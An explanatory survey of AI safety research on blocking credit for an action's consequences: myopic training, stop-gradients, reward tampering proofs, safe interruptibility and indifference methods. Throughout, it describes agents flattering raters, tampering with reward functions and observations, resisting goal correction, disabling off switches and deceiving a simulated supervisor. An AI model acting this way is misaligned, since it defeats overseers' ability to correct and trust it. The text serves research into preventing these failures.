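# Training schemes that block gradients through the consequences of actions

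## How actions are credited for their consequences, and how that credit can be blocked

Training adjusts a machine learning system to get higher scores, such as people's ratings of a chatbot's replies or readers' clicks on a recommender's suggestions. But the system's outputs also change the conditions that produce later scores. A reply can put the rater in a good mood for the rest of a conversation, and a month of posts can shift what a reader wants to click on. So the system can raise its score either by doing its task better or by changing whatever produces the score, which may be a piece of software, a sensor, a person or the next input.

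AI safety researchers have proposed several training schemes that withhold credit for the second route. Credit is the part of a later reward or loss that training assigns to an earlier action or output. A blocked path is a route from an action, through its consequences, to the training signal, along which a scheme passes no credit. The action still has its consequences, so the reply still changes the rater's mood, but that change doesn't affect how training adjusts the system.

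### Credit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A policy, nowadays usually a neural network, takes in the current state of its surroundings and gives a probability for each action it could take next. Training looks for parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, written θ) that make the total reward high on average. One large family of methods climbs towards such parameters along the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected total reward rises fastest. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching text, derives it in this form:

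$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\right]$$

Here J is the expected total reward, π is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and r is the reward at each step. In practice, one runs the policy and records what happens. For each action, the first factor gives the change in θ that would make that action more likely in that state. The second factor, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, scales this change and reverses it if the sum is negative. Rewards from before the action are left out because the action cannot have caused them, and including them would add noise to the gradient estimate without changing its average.

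The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's probability of picking each action and the environment's probability of responding as it did. Only the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters θ, so the environment's derivatives with respect to θ are zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that policy-gradient methods work with physical robots, black-box simulators and reward models trained on human preferences because the update never requires a derivative through the environment. The update still credits an action for its consequences, because whatever the action caused shows up in the later rewards, and those rewards scale how strongly the update reinforces the action. If an early reply flattered the rater and the rater then scored three later replies more kindly, the update strengthens the flattery, even though the method has no representation of raters.

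Most methods also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the sum becomes

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ near 1, training is far-sighted. With γ = 0, every term but the first disappears, and training credits each action only with the reward given for that action. This is myopic optimization, the simplest way to block a path. Later rewards still occur, but they don't affect the credit given to earlier actions.

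### Credit through derivatives

The policy gradient can be estimated without differentiating through the environment. Some environments are differentiable, though, such as a physics simulator built for the purpose or a neural network trained to predict what happens next. *SuperMimic* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, trains a network to imitate the simulator and sends gradients back through that network to the policy. Gradients can also pass through a model's earlier outputs when it takes them as input, provided those outputs are continuous numbers. If the outputs are sampled words, the sampling itself blocks the gradient.

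In this setting credit travels by the chain rule. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, writes the effect of the parameters on the reward at step t as

$$\frac{dR_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R_t}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial R_t}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}$$

The second term is credit for having brought the state about, since the state at step t depends on all the earlier actions. (Some of the same credit hides in the first term, because the action itself responds to the state.)

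A stop-gradient removes this credit. TensorFlow's official definition of *tf.raw_ops.StopGradient* says that the operation outputs its input unchanged, and that the software ignores that input when it computes gradients. In a simple example from the documentation of JAX, another numerical library, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, but it is 0 with a stop-gradient around x. The expression equals 9 in both cases. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that no ordinary mathematical function behaves like this. The symbol is therefore a convention about how to differentiate.

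Suppose a system puts effort a into pleasing its rater. This lowers its current score by a² and raises its next score by 4a, for a total of 4a − a². At a = 1 the total is 3 and the derivative, 4 − 2a, is +2, so training increases a until it reaches 2. If we put a stop-gradient on the rater's state, through which a affects the next score, the total at a = 1 is still 3. But the derivative is now −2a, or −2, so training drives a down to 0.

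However, a stop-gradient in a program is poor evidence that later consequences go uncredited, because programmers often use the operation for other purposes. In one standard method, for which JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives the code, a network estimates the future reward from each state. Each update moves the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, which the update treats as a constant. Credit for distant rewards still moves back, one state per update. Deng's algorithm detaches the state at regular intervals to keep long chains of derivatives stable. In one variant, a learned estimate of all later reward stays connected to the last state before the cut, so credit for what lies beyond the cut comes back through that estimate. In the other variant, the later rewards enter as plain numbers, so no gradient comes back through them.

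"Blocking gradients" therefore has to cover both cases. If the world is differentiable, a stop-gradient can block the credit. If the world is a black box, there is no derivative through it to stop, so a scheme has to change the rewards that multiply each action's update, either by dropping the later ones or by replacing them. Confusing the two cases can undo a block. Treutlein and Hudson consider a predictor whose forecasts influence the outcome. Training that differentiates the score on each observed outcome takes the outcome as given, but applying a policy gradient to the same scores again gives the predictor credit for moving the outcome. The terminology adds to the confusion, since the essay *Partial Agency* gives "myopia", "stop-gradients" and "directionality" as names for roughly the same idea.

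### Three answers and one rater

Suppose a system can give one of three answers to a question, and the same rater scores it now and again later. For simplicity, assume the later score depends only on which answer the system gave first. Answer A is plain and adequate, answer B scores zero at first but leaves the rater feeling generous, and answer C flatters the rater.

| Answer | Score now | Score later | Full credit | One-step credit |
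|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

B scores highest under full credit, and C scores highest under one-step credit. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per answer and starts by choosing each answer a third of the time. The expected update raises the numbers for answers that score above the average and lowers the rest. Under full credit the average is 3.7, so the numbers for B and C both rise, B's by more. Under one-step credit the average is 1.3, and only C's number rises. Blocking removes the incentive to invest in the rater but keeps the incentive to flatter, because flattery is rewarded within a single step.

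The discount factor γ can also be between 0 and 1. B beats C when 5γ > 3 + γ, which means γ > 0.75. A, the honest answer, doesn't win at any value of γ, because C scores more now and the same later. Only a better score for the first step would change that.

One-step credit also discards useful answers. Suppose answer D is a clarifying question that earns 0 now and 5 later because it makes the next reply much better. B earns the same scores, so one-step credit discards both and full credit rewards both. To keep D and discard B, training needs information that the two scores do not contain, which is why several schemes use an overseer who judges beforehand whether a step is a good idea.

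### Tampering and manipulation

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In this literature, an agent is any system that takes actions to maximize a reward. Tampering, which comes in several kinds, means raising the observed reward by influencing the process that produces it.

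Tampering with the reward function changes the program that turns events into a number. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Tampering with the inputs corrupts the data the function receives but leaves the function unchanged. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. When developers train the reward function on human feedback, an agent can also tamper with that feedback. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

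Manipulation raises the observed reward by changing the beliefs, preferences or mood of the person who gives the reward or is measured by it. A recommender rewarded for clicks might show posts that stir strong emotions, because agitated readers' clicks are easier to predict. Answers B and C are both manipulation, B over two steps and C within one.

These definitions do not cover exploiting a reward function that mistakenly rewards the wrong behavior, because the process that produces the reward is still working as built. Everitt and colleagues state that their remedies for tampering leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

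### Reading a causal influence diagram

Much of the theory relies on causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can influence the second. A dotted arrow into a square marks information that the agent has when it decides. Checking for a path that follows the arrows from a decision, through some variable X, to a reward shows whether the agent could gain by controlling X.

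*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this rule for diagrams with a single decision. It says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if choosing its influence on X separately from the other effects of its decision would change the expected reward under every optimal policy. When no path runs from the decision through X to the reward, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so this choice makes no difference. The paper also proves the converse by showing how to construct, for any diagram with such a path, a case in which the incentive exists.

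The worked example is a recommender that decides which posts to show and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence clicks both directly and by changing the reader's opinions, so the system may gain by shifting those opinions. The opinions the reader held before seeing any posts also affect clicks, but the system can't control them because there is no causal path to them from its decision.

The proposed repair rewards the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the reader's preferences. Posts can still shift the reader's opinions, but those shifts no longer affect the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the reader would have clicked before any shift. If its predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts, the system can again be rewarded for changing opinions. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how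 each post would do if offered on its own.

The same reading explains the rater example. B uses the path from the answer to the rater's later mood to the later score, and C uses the path from the answer to the rater's present mood to the present score. One-step credit deletes the later score from the diagram, so B's path no longer ends in a reward, while C's path is unchanged.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow marks a possible influence, which may be zero. It also does not compare the strengths of incentives, so it would not show that B gives a reward of 5 and C a reward of 4. The arrows themselves are the analyst's assumptions. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of them follow from the design of the agent and its objective, which seems right for the reward program but less so for the reader's opinions.

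### Incentives that exist and incentives a learner responds to

Diagrams show which behaviours would improve performance, but not whether a given training algorithm would find them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. It may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, because the behaviour may be too hard to learn.

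If developers measure how accurately a recommender predicts clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the harder-to-predict readers away. A myopic algorithm hides this incentive because its updates don't account for how today's posts change tomorrow's audience. Similarly, a model would score better on its final test if it were trained on the test questions, and developers hide that incentive by keeping the questions out of training.

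Hiding an incentive is weaker than removing it. Rewarding predicted clicks removes the reader's shifted opinions from the objective. A discount factor of zero only hides the incentive, because it leaves the two-step total unchanged, with B still highest, and uses a learning rule that does not respond to that total. If another process then selects among trained systems by their results over a longer period, it can reveal the incentive again, as Krueger and colleagues found in their experiments.

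They also warn against reading too much into a hidden incentive. A learner with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't thereby have an incentive to preserve them. It may still shift them by accident, or by giving good arguments, which few people would want to prevent. Similarly, a system trained with one-step credit may sometimes put the rater in a generous mood, and training doesn't discourage this unless the answer itself scores badly.

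### Where the path can be blocked

The route from an action to the training signal has several links, and the schemes cut it at different ones.

- A stop-gradient cuts the derivative where an output enters a model of the world or returns as an input.
- Single-turn reward credits a chatbot's reply only with the score for that reply, whatever happens later in the conversation.
- Current-reward-function optimization judges predicted futures by the reward function in force now, so a future change to that function earns nothing.
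- Counterfactual reward uses the reward, or reward function, that would have resulted had the agent followed a fixed, harmless policy.
- Path-specific objectives count an action's effect on the reward along permitted routes only.
- Decoupled approval trains on an overseer's score for a query action, sampled independently of the action that the system takes.
- MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step on its own reward plus an overseer's forecast of its usefulness.
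- Teacher forcing trains a sequence model on the true earlier elements, so its own outputs never become its training inputs.
- Context swapping moves learners between copies of an environment, so that another learner inherits whatever one has invested.

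## Proofs about agents that optimize their current reward function

The case for current-reward-function optimization rests on a set of proofs. Each proof assumes an agent that finds the best possible policy for its objective, and uses a causal influence diagram to determine whether any path to the rewards runs through the reward function. If none does, the agent cannot gain by changing the function, however capable it becomes. By contrast, a sufficiently capable agent may get around locks and encryption.

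A diagram can only rule incentives out, so Everitt and colleagues write that an agent "may have an instrumental goal" to tamper, and they need a worked example to show a case where tampering benefits the agent. The proofs also cover only the objective that developers give the agent, not some other goal that a trained network ends up pursuing.

### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

The worked example is a gridworld, a toy environment made of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and the designer wants diamonds in a goal area. Two numbers, the reward parameters, determine what each object in the goal area earns at every step:

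$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on that parameter's tile. A user occupies another tile and, when the agent visits, sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with these values reversed, so rocks give positive reward and diamonds give negative reward. The rules don't force the agent to visit the user or stay off the parameter tiles, but the designer assumes it will do both.

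A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes whatever reward it observes, so its optimal policy is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, this strategy uses a path from an early action, through the reward function of a later step, to the reward at that step.

### Judging the future by today's function

At step k, the standard agent maximizes the sum of later rewards, each computed by the reward function in force when it arrives. Current-reward-function optimization changes one index in that sum:

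$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here S is the state of the world at step t, Θ is the reward function at the step given by its index, and m is the last step. Instead of predicting future rewards, the agent predicts future states and evaluates them with its current reward function. It can still change future reward functions, but they no longer appear in the sum, and the current one was already in place before the agent acted. The agent therefore needs a predictive model of the world and a reward function it can apply to situations that have not happened.

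Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite brings more utility than leaving the code alone. It may even replace its utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is), but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a related design, the observation-utility maximizer, which applies its own utility function to what it expects to observe. A reinforcement learner instead tries to predict a reward signal that it treats as a black box. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they act on, a capable reinforcement learner works against any strategy for keeping it from seizing its reward signal, and Dewey's design removes this problem. But if such an agent learns its utility function from people,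 it could have a reason to drug them to make its job easier.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the idea in theorems. Its example is a chess-playing agent that can use a bug in its text interface to submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1. If the agent judges each future moment by the utility function it has at that moment, sending the command is optimal, because a constant 1 gives the highest total any policy can reach, 1/(1 − γ). If the agent instead judges the future by its current function and predicts how it would play after the change, it doesn't send the command, because playing worse chess would lower its expected total.

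The proof works by induction. Suppose an optimal agent adopted a new policy that does worse, by the current function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the switch would lower its expected total, which contradicts its optimality. The same argument applies at each later step, so no optimal policy makes such a switch. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the utility function alone. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it. It also doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report false wins.

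### Two ways of handling a change of goals

An agent that optimizes its current reward function is time-inconsistent, meaning its later actions may work against its earlier plans. While the function rewards rocks, the agent pushes rocks into the goal area. If the user then corrects the function to reward diamonds, the agent pushes the rocks out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by whether the agent accounts for such a reversal when it plans.

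A TI-considering agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) predicts which reward function it will have later and how it will then act. It does this by planning backwards. It finds the best last action for every state and every reward function it might have by then, uses this to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. A future in which the agent switches to diamonds is bad according to its current reward function, so the agent gains by preventing the correction. Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect their goals for this reason.

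A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would optimize its current reward function until the end. It takes the first action of that plan, then plans again with whatever reward function it has by then. This is simpler to compute because the agent doesn't have to predict its future reward functions.

This example is a simplified version of the gridworld with one rock and one diamond in reach. The agent starts with the faulty reward function, which gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The last three columns give the reward per step that each agent's objective assigns to a plan once the objects are in place.

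| Plan | What ends up in the goal area | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the tiles | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visit the user | Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond parameter | Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The standard agent flips the parameter. The TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the tiles, and it gathers rocks for the rest of the game. The TI-ignoring agent gives all three plans the same score, because it predicts that it will keep gathering rocks under each one. It neither seeks nor resists correction, so it takes whichever route is most convenient. In the full gridworld, it passes the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers diamonds, as the designer intended.

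That last outcome depends partly on the layout. The user's tile is next to the agent's starting tile, on the way to the objects, and the parameter tiles are off to the side. If the user were in a far corner, a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. If a parameter tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would step on it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification assigns the same value to a plan with or without the modification, so it may, for example, damage its own circuits by accident.

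The choice between the designs therefore depends on which failure the developers fear more. The 2016 theorems assume that the agent's original utility function is right and measure performance by it. Only the agent that foresees its own changes does well by that measure. In the gridworld the original function is wrong, and the same foresight leads the agent to preserve the error. Such an agent may also remove its own ability to learn, if learning would change its utility function, or stop exploring, if exploration lowers the utility it expects. Everitt and colleagues examine agents that plan for corrections without resisting them, by using direct learning of the intended reward or counterfactual reward functions.

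### What the proofs assume

Three assumptions, each a missing arrow in the diagram, carry these results.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the function. An agent might then benefit today from rewriting tomorrow's reward function, because the change could convince others that it will cooperate.

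The reward function must also be state-based. The score that today's function gives a future step may depend on the state of the world at that step but not on which reward function is in force by then. If today's function instead gave a point whenever the later function returned its maximum, rewriting the later function would again be an easy way to earn points, even though today's function does all the scoring.

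Finally, the reward functions must be uninformative about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent might tamper with its function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful for later plans.

The proof that TI-ignoring agents have no incentive to influence the reward function needs only the first two assumptions. These agents plan as if they would never observe their later reward functions, so they cannot plan to learn from them. The weaker result for TI-considering agents, that their only possible incentive regarding the reward function is to preserve it, needs all three. Preserving it here still allows the agent to accept a new function, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new one is also optimal under the old.

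Everitt and colleagues expect that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions. For example, engineers inspect the reward model that scores a commercial chatbot and change the system in response to what they find. The analysis covers agents that learn while they act in the environment where the rewards arise, but not training on previously collected data, which Everitt and colleagues leave for later work.

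### Interruption, Sarsa and Q-learning

The TI-ignoring design adapts an idea from work on off switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of the task, they unintentionally give it more reason to stay indoors.

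Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy instead of an event in the world:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi) = \theta I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi$$

Here π is the policy being learned, π^INT is the behaviour that the override imposes, and I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ, which rises towards 1 over time, limits how often the override takes effect so that the agent still explores enough to learn. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite these overrides, its own policy becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions.

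An example from the paper illustrates the incentive to avoid interruptions. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can stay in one place and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8. Or it can move between two places and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but an override in the second place may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the override happens at least half the time, the second plan is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account will never enter the place where people can interrupt it.

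Whether a learning algorithm counts them can depend on a detail of its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q, one for each action in each state. After each step they move the value of the last action towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

The Sarsa target uses the value of a′, the next action the agent actually takes. If an override forces a worthless action, its low value reduces the target for the previous step, and the agent learns to avoid the situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the agent gets to take it, so the override does not affect the target. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible when the environment has finitely many states, the agent can reach every state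 from every other, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Off-policy algorithms would be safely interruptible, and on-policy algorithms would not. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar division for reward functions, in which some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and algorithms such as Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

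Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested how algorithms respond to overrides and found that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict its response. They distinguished two versions of Sarsa: empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed, while virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as if there were no override. Both are on-policy, yet virtual Sarsa provably converges to the same values as off-policy Q-learning. They also tested evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

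The experiments ran each algorithm in three environments. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. In the third, the agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and the reward is higher in reality. Cheating adds 1 to the reward in both places. However, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act in reality, and if the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

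| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under simulated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in reality, gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in reality, gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves in simulation, cheats in reality |

The whisky column shows the drawback of indifference that the 2016 theorems predicted. An algorithm that ignores interference leaves the off switch alone, but for the same reason it fails to protect itself from damage. In the oversight test, evolution strategies scored highest by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable there, despite their low scores, because their failed attempts to cheat make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

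These experiments only partly support the suggestion about Sarsa and Q-learning, because they modify the agent's actions and not its reward function. Q-learning also learns from whatever rewards it receives, even if the reward function has changed. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a Q-learner could discover that flipping a parameter leads to more reward, as any standard agent could. Q-learning ignores overrides of its future actions, but it does not evaluate future outcomes with its current reward function, and the proof about TI-ignoring agents requires both.

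### Tampering with the inputs

Optimizing the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from corrupting the information that the reward function receives. In a second version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward function see only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view, and the fake diamond stays in view as the agent moves. The policy with the highest observed reward is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. The reward function never changes, so the current one also counts the fake diamonds as real.

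Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had studied the general problem in 2011 with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In Hibbard's account of their argument, if the box exists, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step by using it and a lower average reward r by not using it. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is sure to be worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.83 when r is 0.8, and an agent can raise P close to 1 by exploring.

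An agent that shares its sensors with the reward function has a reason not to fake the reward function's observations, because doing so would also deprive the agent of accurate information it may need to earn later rewards. An agent with separate sensors doesn't have this reason.

A history-based reward function takes as input everything the agent has done and observed so far, so its rewards can depend on exactly which deterministic policy the agent has followed. If some such policy reliably does the task, there exists a reward function that rewards the agent only for following it. In the gridworld, that function rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, then walks to the right, then stops. This result is nearly useless in practice, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who could write that reward function could more easily program the policy directly. A useful function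 would have to recognize a finished task however the agent completed it, and the proof gives no method for finding one. History-based rewards also can't prevent tampering with the reward function, since the old function no longer affects the agent's reward once a new one has replaced it. To prevent tampering, developers would have to combine them with a scheme such as current-reward-function optimization.

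Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He wants them to be happy and judges that they are reasonably happy from his mental picture of them resting in the kitchen, so a false image of happy dogs would not give him what he wants. In his formal version, the agent finds the program that best explains its history, and the reward is a probability-weighted average over the hidden states the program might be in. Hibbard shows in two examples that such an agent doesn't use the delusion box, but he doesn't prove this for a general class of agents. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match.

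Everitt and colleagues call these belief-based rewards. In the gridworld they can work because the agent's view is accurate at the start, and the agent can clear the fake images by trying to add a fifth. A model trained to predict what the agent will see next therefore has to track where the real diamonds are.

Belief-based rewards bring back time-inconsistency, since the predictive model can change just as the reward function can. A model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), then list the possibilities in the opposite order after retraining and represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the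 model if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private.

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. This result requires a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. In the gridworld, a designer could look up where the agent believes each diamond is, but in a large neural network the beliefs are unlabelled patterns of internal activity. If the reward function misreads some of those patterns, the agent can earn reward by getting into the states that produce them.

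## Proofs about counterfactual rewards and path-specific objectives

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections to its reward function, but it can't prepare for them because it plans as if none will come. Another family of schemes lets the agent plan over its full horizon, including future corrections. In the agent's calculation, the designer replaces a variable the agent could influence with its counterfactual value, which is the value it would have had if the agent had behaved in some other, harmless way. The agent can still change the real variable, but doing so no longer raises its score.

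### Indifference methods

A shutdown button is a simple example of a variable that an agent should not try to control. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under some assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will cause or prevent the press, depending on which outcome it expects to be better, unless it values the two equally. A fixed bonus for shutting down can't keep the two values equal, because the value of continuing to run changes from moment to moment.

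Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, collected ways to create the balance by adjusting the reward, even when the designers don't fully understand the reward function. In their example, a robot at a concert venue decides at the door who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough, and their looks correctly indicate whether they are two times in three. The robot loses a point whenever it asks for ID. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, and the robot also loses a point if the human finds that it made the wrong decision. At the bar it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

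The robot averages about 0.5 points per visitor if it goes by looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, because the rare penalties subtract much less than the extra drinks add. So the highest-scoring strategy is to serve nearly the whole crowd, including the minors.

One remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces "has a wristband" in the reward with "would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". The robot can't change that fact, so giving out extra wristbands doesn't increase its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are old enough. Always checking ID would be a bad policy, averaging −1 point per visitor, but the robot never has to follow this default policy, which is used only to define the reward.

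The policy counterfactual doesn't help if people want to use the real event to control the agent. For example, if a manager took away an adult's wristband for being drunk, the robot would still earn a point for serving that person. For such cases the paper proposes a causal counterfactual, which ties the reward to events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the real one. In the example, a drink counts only if a human has checked the visitor's ID, and the robot can't influence whom the human checks.

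A third method is for switching an agent from one reward function to another. At the switch, the agent receives a one-time corrective reward:

$$C = V^*(\text{old}) - V(\text{new})$$

The first term is the most the agent could still have expected under the old function, and the second is what it expects under the new one. The compensating reward makes up for whatever the agent loses by the switch and cancels whatever it could gain by preparing for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for the old function before the switch and for the new one afterwards. However, the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation rule, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest shrinking the second term slightly so that the agent gains by keeping the rule.

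The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that compensates the agent, on shutdown, for the reward it would have expected from the moment it reached the place where people can shut it down. The agent may still do better by taking a route that avoids that place.

### Counterfactual reward functions and direct learning

Everitt and colleagues apply the policy counterfactual to the reward function itself. The designer writes a fixed policy, π^safe, that has as little influence as possible on the people who update the reward function. To judge a plan, the agent first predicts the states the plan leads to and the updates people would make along the way. From these it infers which reward functions people would have set if it had followed π^safe from the start. It then scores the predicted states with those functions:

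$$\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i;\tilde\Theta_i)$$

Here S is the state that the agent's real plan leads to, and Θ̃ is the counterfactual reward function at each step. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, π^safe could be the policy of walking to the user and staying there. The user would then set the reward parameters to favour diamonds, so an agent that has learned how the user responds gathers diamonds and gains nothing by flipping a parameter.

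In direct learning, the agent assumes that there is one intended reward function, which it can't observe, and treats everything it gets from the user as evidence about it, instead of using a changeable reward function. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each candidate function by the probability of the user's data if that candidate were the intended one. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible. When the agent evaluates a possible future, it has to use the beliefs it would hold after learning in that future. If it uses its current best guess throughout, it becomes a TI-ignoring agent and can't plan for what it will learn.

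The proofs for both designs apply the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimization to the user's updates or data. Every path from an update to a reward then runs through the agent's own later actions, so influencing an update can help the agent only by giving it better information. Under Claim 4, a direct-learning agent's only possible instrumental goal regarding the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. Under Claim 5, a counterfactual agent's only such goal regarding the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

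### Learning processes that an agent cannot steer

Both designs are uninfluenceable, a term from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function it produces depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A weaker property is unriggability, which means that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the expected value of the learned reward function.

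In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is the easier career, so it gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child can't change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is then unriggable, but the choice still affects the answer when the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

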